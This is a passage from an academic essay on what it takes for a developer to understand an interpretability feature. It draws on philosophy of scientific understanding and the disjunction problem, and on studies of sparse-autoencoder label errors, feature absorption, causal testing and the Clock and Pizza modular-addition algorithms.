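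Strevens's earlier paper, *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), distinguishes understanding *why* something happens from understanding *with* a theory. To understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, which Strevens argues takes more than knowing the explanation. A person can know that water is H₂O, for example, while "H₂O" is only a symbol to her for some molecule or other. To understand with a theory is to be able to use it to explain a range of phenomena, and a person's understanding is better when she can explain a larger share of what the theory could explain. Of these accounts, understanding with a theory is the closest to what a developer needs to meet the theory requirement.

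### Where the accounts disagree

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires the ability to produce explanations or only to follow them. Strevens reads de Regt and Dieks, in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, as requiring the ability to construct an explanation from its parts. He thinks this is too strict, because many people understand the tides but lack the mathematics or imagination to have constructed the explanation from the physics of gravity. He regards this ability as strong evidence of understanding why, but not as a condition for it. He leaves the question open for understanding with a theory.

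Hills takes an intermediate position, requiring that the person be able to give the explanation in their own words. Even this would exclude a case that Strevens takes from Peter Lipton. After playing with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, someone may see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky but be able to explain it only by showing people the orrery. Strevens thinks this person still grasps the explanation.

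A larger dispute concerns what counts as grasping a property. Strevens (2024) argues that it is only the ability to recognise instances, and that a person's grasp improves as she recognises them more accurately and in greater variety. What she can do with that information doesn't count. He contrasts this with accounts like Hills's, on which using the information counts as much as acquiring it. Strevens gives the example of a child who has just learned that a prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself. He says that she grasps the property firmly because she can check whether a number is prime, even though she can't prove anything about primes.

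Strevens concedes much to the other side, however. He agrees that the child doesn't understand everything about primes, and he calls grasp only a first step. He also grants that recognising the hidden properties in scientific theories takes theory. A physicist can't see electric charge, so she must infer it from a spark or a meter reading, and the beliefs that let her infer it also let her predict what the charge will do. The dispute is partly over the word "grasp", since a person can grasp a property in Strevens's sense without grasping a theory of it.

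The accounts also differ over outside help. Strevens does not count recognition that depends on other people, such as recognising trilobites (extinct sea animals) only because a museum has labelled them, but he does count recognition with instruments. It is unclear whether this includes the developer who reported ergative case whenever feature 2,041 was active, since the feature could be considered an instrument. But the developer had no reason to connect the feature with grammar, whereas a physicist has reasons to connect her meter's reading with charge.

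De Regt and Dieks's criterion depends on context, so a theory may be intelligible to scientists at one time and not at another. For Wilkenfeld, context also affects which inferences count as useful. On both accounts, a question like "Does she understand deception?" may have no answer until someone specifies the context. Strevens's measures depend less on context, since the share of cases a theory could explain doesn't change with who is asking.

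### Whether the theory has to be true

In the early eighteenth century, the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it when burning. The theory connected facts that had seemed mostly unrelated. According to the theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. A metal heated in air turns to powder because it loses phlogiston, and heating the powder with charcoal, which is full of phlogiston, turns it back into metal. Strevens notes that the theory even gave chemists reliable ways to detect oxygen, which they called "dephlogisticated air".

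Later writers were scathing about the phlogiston theory, and one historian in 1957 called it a "theory of unreason". The science writer Philip Ball defends it in *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea*. *Making the unreal real* goes further and argues that although phlogiston does not exist, it passes the tests that some philosophers use to tell which entities are real, such as whether scientists can manipulate them.

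Burning things take up oxygen rather than giving off phlogiston. Metals therefore gain weight when they burn, which is a problem for phlogiston theory because it holds that they lose something. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, an ad hoc assumption that counts against the theory's coherence. But chemists knew about the weight gain long before most of them gave up phlogiston, and in the meantime the theory would have done well on most tests of coherence and richness.

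Strevens distinguishes understanding with a theory from understanding why something happens. The first requires only explanations that would be correct if the theory were true, whereas the second requires a correct explanation. He can therefore say that historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory well, but that its supporters did not understand combustion. Kvanvig is more lenient and allows some falsehoods if they are peripheral. de Regt (2015) drops the demand for truth. He treats understanding as a skill in using a theory to predict how things behave, and says that the theory's intelligibility is what matters. He and Victor Gijsbers later defended this position in the chapter *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*.

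Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), uses the falsehoods in good science to argue that a theory can provide understanding without being entirely true. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, belongs to a model in which molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but students who learn the model understand gases better than they did before. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, describe the interpretation of this law as the front line of the debate over whether understanding requires truth.

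Fleisher uses the same law to distinguish an idealisation, which is a deliberate and useful misdescription, from a mere distortion. He says an idealisation typically makes the model simple enough to follow, shows what makes no difference, and leaves out some real causes so that people can concentrate on others. For example, the law shows that the attraction between molecules makes no difference by setting it to zero, which every competent user knows to be false. He warns that these three signs are not conclusive, since a mistake can also make a model simpler, and that they count only alongside ordinary marks of success such as good predictions.

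Fleisher then applies this to LIME, a tool for explaining individual decisions of a complicated AI model. For a photograph, LIME makes many copies with different parts greyed out, records how the model classifies each copy, and fits a simple linear equation to the results. Critics object that the model doesn't compute anything like that equation, so LIME offers only a rationalisation. Fleisher replies that the equation misdescribes the model just as the gas law misdescribes molecules, but can still show which parts of the picture mattered. In one case, LIME revealed that a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

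Phlogiston theory was also simple, and its predictions were often good. Strevens's account of idealisation makes it easier to see how it differs from the gas law. On this account, the false assumption in a good model stands for a true claim about what makes no difference. The assumption that gas molecules don't attract one another stands for the claim that their attraction makes no noticeable difference to the pressure, which is true when the gas is thin enough. Phlogiston can't be defended this way, because according to the theory it is what makes the difference between things that burn and things that don't.

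This suggests a standard for developers that is weaker than literal truth. A developer's theory of a property may simplify, provided that it is right about what makes the difference in the cases where she will rely on it, and that she knows where the simplifications stop working. A chemist who believed in phlogiston could correctly predict that a candle in a jar would go out. But he could be badly wrong about the weight of the ash from burnt magnesium, and he could not have told from the theory that it would fail there.

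### Two people who know about acids

Suppose a pupil knows only that acids turn blue litmus paper red. A chemist knows that an acid is a substance that gives up protons (hydrogen ions) and knows what the pH scale measures. The table shows how each could answer six questions.

| Question | Pupil | Chemist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will a solution of ammonium chloride, a white salt, be acidic? | Can't say without dipping the paper in, and the colour may be unclear | Yes, weakly, because the ammonium part has a proton to give up |
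| What else should we expect of a liquid that turns litmus red? | Nothing in particular | It will fizz on chalk, conduct electricity and become less acidic if we add an alkali |
| How could we detect an acid without litmus? | Doesn't know | With a pH meter, or by seeing whether it fizzes on baking soda |
| What happens if we keep adding water to an acid? | Doesn't know | The pH rises towards 7 but never passes it |
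| Dry hydrogen chloride gas leaves dry litmus blue. Is it an acid? | No | Yes, but it needs water to take up its protons before the paper can show it |
| Why does litmus turn red? | That is what acids do to it | Molecules of the dye pick up protons, which changes the colours they absorb |

With her strips of paper, the pupil can sort lemon juice, vinegar and soapy water as well as the chemist can, and on Strevens's account of recognition she has some grasp of what an acid is. Her one belief is also consistent. Where she fails, she usually has no answer, but she gives a wrong one about the dry gas and cannot discover the error because litmus is the only evidence she can use.

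The chemist derives nearly all his answers from the idea that acids give up protons, together with some ordinary chemistry. This is compression in Wilkenfeld's sense, and it is also why his answers support one another. If he forgot that acids fizz on chalk, he could work it out again. But a third person who had memorised "acids are proton donors" without knowing what a proton was or what happened to it would do little better than the pupil.

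The chemist's theory is also idealised and limited. In water, protons attach to water molecules, although the phrase "hydrogen ions" suggests that they float freely. This makes no difference to any of the six answers. But the theory fails on boron trifluoride, which contains no hydrogen but behaves like an acid in many reactions that involve no water. In 1923 Gilbert Lewis proposed a broader theory that covers it, defining acids as substances that accept a pair of electrons. A chemist who had never heard of Lewis's theory would be stuck on boron trifluoride, much as the pupil is stuck on the dry gas.

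### Questions for someone who claims to grasp a theory

The same kinds of question work for other properties, with additions to test coherence and truth:

1. What are the main claims of your theory, and which of them could you work out again from the others if you forgot them?
2. If the property is present, what else should we expect to find?
3. What are two ways of telling that it is present that don't depend on each other?
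4. Here is a case you haven't seen. Does it have the property, and why?
5. If we changed this one condition, roughly what would happen?
6. Which known cases seem to go against your theory, and how does the theory explain them?
7. Where does your theory simplify, and in which cases would that give you a wrong answer?

The questioner should choose cases that the person could not have rehearsed, because Strevens's biology student would do well on the ones in his textbook. The questioner also needs an independent way to check the answers, or she will reward confident answers whether or not they are right. The person may have learned the theory from an expert but should answer without asking one.

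Results on such a test are a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. A person may answer accurately about a few cases or less accurately about many, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. Lawrence and colleagues report a similar point from the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who holds that understanding depends on having a model that is both accurate and comprehensive. These aims can conflict, because including more of what a phenomenon depends on can make the model less accurate. A useful verdict therefore specifies the questions a person could answer and the range of cases in which her answers were accurate.

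## Establishing which property a feature tracks

A developer who could answer all of those questions about deception would still misjudge a feature labeled "deception" if it actually tracked talk of secrets. She has to find out which property the feature tracks before she applies a theory.

### Many properties, the same examples

Suppose the twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly all mention coffee. They may also all mention hot drinks, contain the letters "coff" and come from reviews of cafés. If so, the passages support each of these labels equally well, and twenty more of the same kind wouldn't help. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several hypotheses and doesn't show which is correct.

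In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) discusses a network that researchers trained to recognise scenes such as hangars and airfields. Part of the network responded to aeroplanes, and the researchers concluded that it had learned the concept "airplane". Räz objects that the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. He adds that some labelling methods choose from a fixed list of concepts, so they return the best label on the list even when the right one isn't there.

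*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs that fall under it, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. A label is right to the extent that the two sets coincide. Its errors are the inputs that fall under the concept but don't activate the feature, and those that activate the feature but don't fall under the concept. The paper also distinguishes a match on the available data from a match over the whole space of activations. This distinction matters because two labels can pick out the same passages in every text a developer has, yet differ on texts she has never seen.

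### A horse, or a horse or a cow at night

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to explain what thoughts are about. According to causal theories, a mental state is about whatever causes it. Suppose someone looks out of her window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. The cow causes a brain state that horses usually cause. We would like to say that this state means "horse" and that she is wrong. But if cows at night also cause the state, a causal theory gives no obvious reason to prefer "horse" to "horse or cow at night", and on the second reading she has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the disjunction problem and traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

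One proposed solution is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, which would exclude dark nights. But even in daylight, a horse causes the state by way of an image on the retina, so this restriction doesn't settle whether the state means "horse" or "retinal image of a horse". Another proposed solution is that the state means "horse" because its function, set by evolution or learning, is to detect horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrate the problem with this using a frog that snaps at flies, which look to it like black dots. Evolution could have favoured the frog's eye for detecting flies, or for detecting black dots that were usually flies. No solution is generally accepted.

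*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a post written as a dialogue, applies the problem to interpretability using a hypothetical neural state that correlates with pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also responds to an impersonator. In language models, tokens correspond to the retinal image, since a mention of coffee can activate a feature only through tokens such as "coff".

Researchers also disagree about whether function can settle what a language model's features mean. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that fine-tuning on human preferences can give internal states functions that concern the world, and that training on text alone may do so in limited domains. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that features represent which words occur together until fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *Doing without etiological functions in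 AI metasemantics* (2026) looks for an account that doesn't depend on a system's causal history.

Without waiting for philosophers to agree, a developer can find out which inputs activate a feature and whether the model then treats them all alike. Suppose a feature labeled "horse" activates when a story describes a large animal in a dark field, and the animal is a cow. If the model continues the story with a mane and a saddle, it is useful to say that the feature means "horse" and that the model has made an error. If the model is as likely to mention horns as a mane, "horse or cow at night" is the better label.

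### Precision and recall

The passages that activate a feature most strongly are the least likely to expose a bad label. Suppose a developer runs a million tokens of text through a model. The feature fires on 1,000 tokens, the property described in its label is present at 2,000, and 800 tokens are in both groups.

| | Property present | Property absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature active | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
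| Feature inactive | 1,200 | 997,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision measures specificity as the share of the feature's activations on which the property is present, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Recall measures sensitivity as the share of the property's instances on which the feature is active, here 800 of 2,000, or 40%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.53 here.

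If the 200 false alarms are all weak activations, even the top five hundred passages will all contain the property, and the label will look perfect to a developer who reads only those. To find the false alarms, the developer can divide the activations into bands from weakest to strongest and read some passages from each. Huben and colleagues found that labels scored significantly worse on randomly chosen fragments of text than on a mixture of random and top fragments, although the features still scored better than the baselines.

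Reading more activations won't reveal the 1,200 misses, because the feature is inactive on all of them. The developer has to find instances of the property without using the feature, for example by having a person or another model mark them. The property occurs at only one token in 500, so a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain about two instances. She would do better to choose texts where the property is common. If she marks 500 instances and the feature fires on 200, she can estimate recall at 40%, as long as the instances in those texts are typical.

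### Why features miss cases

Training a sparse autoencoder can itself produce features with low recall. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by two perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation vector on the token "short" is their sum. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the vector alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the second arrangement, in which the "starts with S" feature stays off when the word is "short".

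Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this "feature absorption". They first produced it with artificial data built from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one could occur only alongside a second, more common one, the feature for the common one stopped firing wherever the rarer one was present.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by testing features for the first letters of words, which anyone can check. In one autoencoder, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", activated instead. Switching off feature 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more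 than switching off any other feature. When the researchers removed the part of feature 1085 that pointed in the "starts with S" direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. So feature 1085 had been supplying the information that "short" begins with S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. They also found that autoencoders with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall on first letters, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall. No setting did as well as a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Their count of absorption is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly activates in its place. *SAEBench* (2025) added a measure of partial absorption,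 and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the test from first letters to families of concepts.

The disjunction problem comes up here too. Feature 6510 could mean "starts with S" and fail on "short", or it could mean "starts with S, except for 'short'". The second reading describes more accurately when the feature fires. But the model can identify the first letter of "short", so the exception comes from how the autoencoder divided up the activations, not from an error by the model. Such exceptions matter to anyone who uses a feature as an alarm. If a general "deception" feature stayed off whenever a more specific "forged invoice" feature was on, a developer watching only the general one would miss the forgery.

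### Other texts and near misses

A label based on one collection of text may describe a quirk of that collection. If every threat in the collection comes from a crime novel, a feature that tracks the style of crime novels will look like a feature for threats. Testing the feature on emails, news reports and chat logs would show which of the two it tracks. But new sources don't help with properties that go together nearly everywhere, such as being about coffee and containing the letters "coff". To separate these, the developer needs near-miss pairs, which are very similar passages that differ in one of the candidate properties, and she may have to write them herself. Räz recommends synthetic data and a combination of methods, though he expects them to solve the problem only to some extent.

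Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, show how much near misses can reveal. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using a ready-made autoencoder with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model, o4-mini, had labeled the features. They began with a feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which behaved as its label suggested. It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly on sentences closer to the topic. When they increased its activation, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

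Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it fired on "coffin" as well as "coffee". Given the opening of a sentence about people at a funeral lowering something into the ground, the model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when the feature was turned far down. The feature seems to track the token "coff", whatever the word means.

Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labeled as being about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals", and turning it up made the model write "morning" repeatedly. One labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired on the exposure setting of a camera. One labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison". Another, labeled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens,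 which the top examples alone would not have revealed.

Similar labels didn't guarantee similar behaviour either. More than 150 features across the model had labels that mentioned coffee, and five of them were in layer 18. For each of these five, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that fit its label. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four in only two of the five groups. Three features in different layers had exactly the same label, "references to coffee", but activated differently on the same text.

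Ronge and colleagues say these examples are not a representative sample. Several other features they tried, including ones for regret and for lists, matched their labels both when they fired and when the researchers turned them up. We therefore can't estimate from this study what share of labels are wrong, but it does show that some wrong labels can be caught by testing the feature on a few well-chosen words.

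Near misses are also limited because someone has to think of them. A researcher who suspects that spelling matters will quickly think of using coffins as an example. But nobody can write a near miss for a property that has not occurred to them, or for one that people have no word for.

### Scoring a label

Nobody can test millions of features by hand, so researchers score labels automatically. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a typical procedure for neurons, which also works for features. A language model writes a label for a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly. Then, using only that label, it sorts 20 new passages by whether the neuron is active on them. The neuron is active on ten of the 20, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. Over 100 randomly chosen neurons, the labels scored 0.866 in a model designed to have few active neurons and 0.565 in a small ordinary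 model.

A high score shows that a description predicts activations on passages the labeller has not seen, which rules out many careless labels. It is much weaker evidence about recall. If the scoring model recognises the property perfectly, then for the feature with 80% precision and 40% recall, it will classify about eight of ten active tokens correctly, because about eight have the property. It will almost always classify all ten randomly drawn silent tokens correctly, because only 1,200 of the 999,000 silent tokens have the property. The label therefore scores about 18 out of 20, or 90%, although the feature is silent on 60% of the tokens that have the property.

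The score would be even higher if the test favoured strong activations, as the one in *Sparse Transformer* does, and the feature's false alarms were weak. A developer can make the test harder by including passages that contain the property but don't activate the feature, and passages that resemble these but lack the property.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Some were trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes, and others were versions of those models with randomly set weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, yet in many settings its features got label scores similar to those from the trained models. The autoencoders also reconstructed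 its activations about as well.

This is probably because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. An autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever the word "river" appears, and "the word 'river'" will be a good label for it. So a label can correctly describe what activates a feature even when the network is untrained. But the score can't support the further claim that the feature reflects something the model has learned, such as what rivers are.

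Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised networks and measuring how abstract each feature is. A high score for a feature's label is more informative if the same procedure produces much lower scores on a randomised copy of the model. It is also more informative if the label names something that no single word gives away, such as sarcasm or a bug that spans several lines of code.

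### Causal tests

All the checks so far depend on correlations between the property and the feature. Steering tests what the feature causes, but it helps identify the property only when the rival labels imply different effects. Turning down feature 30028 should remove the word "coffee" from the model's output whether the feature tracks the drink or the letters. The funeral sentence was a good test because "coffin" should disappear only if the feature tracks the letters.

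Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs:

1. **Association:** does the feature tend to be active when the model refuses a request?
2. **Intervention:** does changing the feature change how often the model refuses?
3. **Counterfactual:** on this particular request, which the model granted, would changing the feature have made it refuse?

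Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one. Label scores belong to the first rung and steering to the second. Even when steering succeeds, we don't know whether the model normally uses the feature to produce the behavior or whether steering the feature is just one way to cause it. The feature's direction could also mix several properties.

Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what their evidence can identify. They define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals which one is magnetised. Similarly, if happy texts in a collection are always about holidays, no amount of data from that collection will show whether a feature tracks happiness or holidays. The accurate claim would be that it tracks happiness,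 holidays or both.

A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure depends partly on how one reads words like "encodes", which the researchers treated as possibly causal. They blame the field's unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Some researchers think this asks too much. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others the pragmatic view that interpretability should be judged by whether it succeeds at well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success at one task is a guide to others only if it rules out explanations that would work for the first task and fail elsewhere. For example, a feature that tracks "coff" would work well for finding coffee reviews on a shopping website, but less well on an undertaker's website, where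 it would also respond to "coffin".

### Better labels and better features

Many of these failures are fixable. A labeller that sees examples from a feature's whole range of activations, along with similar examples that don't activate it, is more likely to notice coffins. Ronge and colleagues list a layer 1 feature labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", so the same automatic procedure could get such a case right. Labellers can also use evidence from the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) wrote labels from the words that a feature makes more likely. These labels described the feature's effects better than labels based on activating texts did, and combining the two worked best overall.

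A better label can correct a feature's description, but it can't make the feature track the property the developer wanted. If recall is low, she may need several features. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L", and the two together identified the letter much better than either did alone. Low recall caused by absorption is harder to repair this way because the missing cases may be scattered over many specific features. Zhang and colleagues consider requiring several features to be active at once. This can exclude false alarms, but it can't recover cases that one of the features misses, and they prove that some concepts remain inseparable even with this requirement.

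*Sparse Transformer* changes the model itself. The new model's high score can't be explained by its larger number of neurons, because an ordinary model of the same width scored only 0.667. But the scoring test doesn't measure recall here either.

A corrected label needs testing like any other. If feature 30028 tracks the token "coff", it should fire on "coffers" whenever the model splits that word into tokens that include "coff", and it should not fire on "espresso". To make these predictions, a developer needs a theory of how the model divides words into tokens, but she doesn't need to know anything about coffee.

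## Checking that the theory explains what the feature does

Suppose a developer has established that a feature tracks Texas. Her theory connects Texas with Dallas, a city in the state, and Austin, its capital. The model connects the feature with other features through learned weights, and those connections may not match hers. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model might use the Texas feature to reach "Austin". Or it might have memorised that "Austin" goes with "Dallas" and "capital", in which case the feature could be active without contributing to the answer. Her label and her beliefs about Texas would then be correct, but they would not explain what the feature does.

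To find out, she can compare the theory with the model link by link:

1. Write down what the theory implies about the property: what counts as evidence for it, what follows from it, and what would be different without it.
2. Look upstream, at the inputs and earlier features that switch the feature on, for links that match the evidence.
3. Look downstream, at the later features and output words that the feature makes more likely, for links that match the consequences.
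4. Steer the feature and see whether the output changes as the theory implies.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) use as their standard an experiment of this kind by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered the Dallas question with "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Anyone who knows the state capitals could have predicted this. If the model had simply memorised that Austin goes with Dallas, the swap should have made no difference.

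The features belonged to a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the model, so the model itself may not have them. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the model, and a badly mistaken substitute would tend to predict changes that did not happen. A bigger drawback is that each prompt takes a great deal of human effort.

### Addition on a clock face

The clearest case of a theory that explains a model's features is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. People add hours on a clock with a modulus of 12, so 7 + 8 is 15, which leaves 3. The same addition can be done with angles. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. They add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3.

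Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with a single layer to add modulo 113. Each number was a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those and got most others wrong, then after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all of them right. (Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".) Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what it had learned to do:

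1. It places each number a on a circle, as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). The angle w is a multiple of 360/113 degrees, so that 113 steps make a whole number of turns. The network uses five circles, with the multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two numbers by the school formulas cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
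4. It adds up the scores from the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single circle would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. On the circle with multiple 14, an answer that is 8 too high lands 3.2 degrees from the correct one and scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. On the circle with multiple 35, the same wrong answer lands 172 degrees away and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

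A developer who has this theory knows which links to look for, and Nanda and colleagues found them. Upstream, the numbers' positions on the circles feed into the neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, an expression built from the sines and cosines of a single circle accounts for over 85% of the variation in activity. Downstream, the output depends almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variation in activity.

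The interventions also supported the theory. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the average penalty by 70%. Removing the ten directions raised the penalty to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

The theory about rotations explains the features, but the more familiar theory of modular addition does not, even though both give the right answer to every sum. In the version most people know, you add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. A developer relying on that theory would look for a feature that indicates whether the total has reached 113, but the algorithm has no such step.

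Even this successful explanation is incomplete. Seventy-nine neurons fit the description less well, and the final formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the outputs. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network with one simple task.

### The same sums by another route

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the Clock and report that some networks do modular addition differently. They used a modulus of 59 and compared two kinds of transformer. One had ordinary attention, which controls how much information the transformer takes from each token. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every token counted equally. Both networks learned to add and arranged the numbers in circles, but the second used a procedure that the researchers named the Pizza.

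The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two points and the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The network gets its answer from which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in.

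The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. Someone who can see this without trigonometry meets de Regt's criterion for understanding a theory. The Clock still works for these pairs because it adds angles, and 30 degrees plus 210 degrees is 240 degrees, or 8. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still harder for the Pizza.

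Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting each network down to a single circle. The network with fixed attention then got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles, whose weak spots fall in different places, it got 91.4% right. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference. The formulas for the two algorithms differ by one factor:

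- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For the single-circle versions of the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

A developer who had looked only at how the two networks represent numbers would have found circles in both. She could have labeled the circles correctly and known all about rotations, yet been wrong about which sums are hard for the second network, because the networks use the circles differently. The Clock has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy had circular representations, and some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line.

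Researchers have since disputed whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies both, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several pieces of partial information. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons instead of single ones, across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention use the same algorithm and equivalent representations. They may well be right at that level of description, but a developer who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs the more detailed account, because only one of Zhong and colleagues'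 two networks had trouble with particular differences between the numbers being added.

Modular multiplication is a case where the researchers' theory was wrong. Networks learn it as well as they learn addition, but the features looked jumbled, with every frequency present at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had used mathematics suited to addition. A suitable analysis shows a few clean frequencies, because the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. For example, to multiply 8 by 10 modulo 11, 8 can be written as 2³ and 10 as 2⁵, because 32 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Adding the exponents gives 2⁸, or 256, which leaves a remainder of 3, the same as the ordinary product, 80. If a developer finds no links that match her theory, she may need a different theory of the same property.

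### A bridge that everyone knows

For the Golden Gate Bridge, the theory of the property is the easy part, since most adults could say that the bridge is an orange suspension bridge in San Francisco. The upstream links of Templeton and colleagues' bridge feature fit this knowledge well, since the feature responds even to "the colored bridge in SF" and to images of the bridge.

The steered model's claim to be the bridge is harder to explain. When someone asked the model "What is your physical form?", it normally replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. Under steering, it described its own orange colour, towers and suspension cables (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Someone who knew the bridge could have predicted the colour and the cables, but nothing about the bridge implies that a chatbot would claim to be it.

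To predict that, a developer would need a hypothesis about the feature's role. Perhaps the feature pushes the model towards the bridge whenever it is about to describe anything, and in this case it was describing itself. She could test this by asking the steered model to describe a teapot. If the model described a teapot with suspension cables, that would support the hypothesis. If it described an ordinary teapot, she would have to look for something specific to how the model represents itself.

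Beckmann and Queloz take the steering result as evidence that the model uses the feature to produce its output. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, is more cautious. He notes that steering has noticeable results only when it pushes a feature beyond its usual level, and that it often breaks the model. The model's description of itself as a bridge is therefore weak evidence about what the feature does when a tourist asks for directions. A better test of the feature's ordinary role would be to turn it off in that conversation and check whether the model can still give the city the bridge is in.

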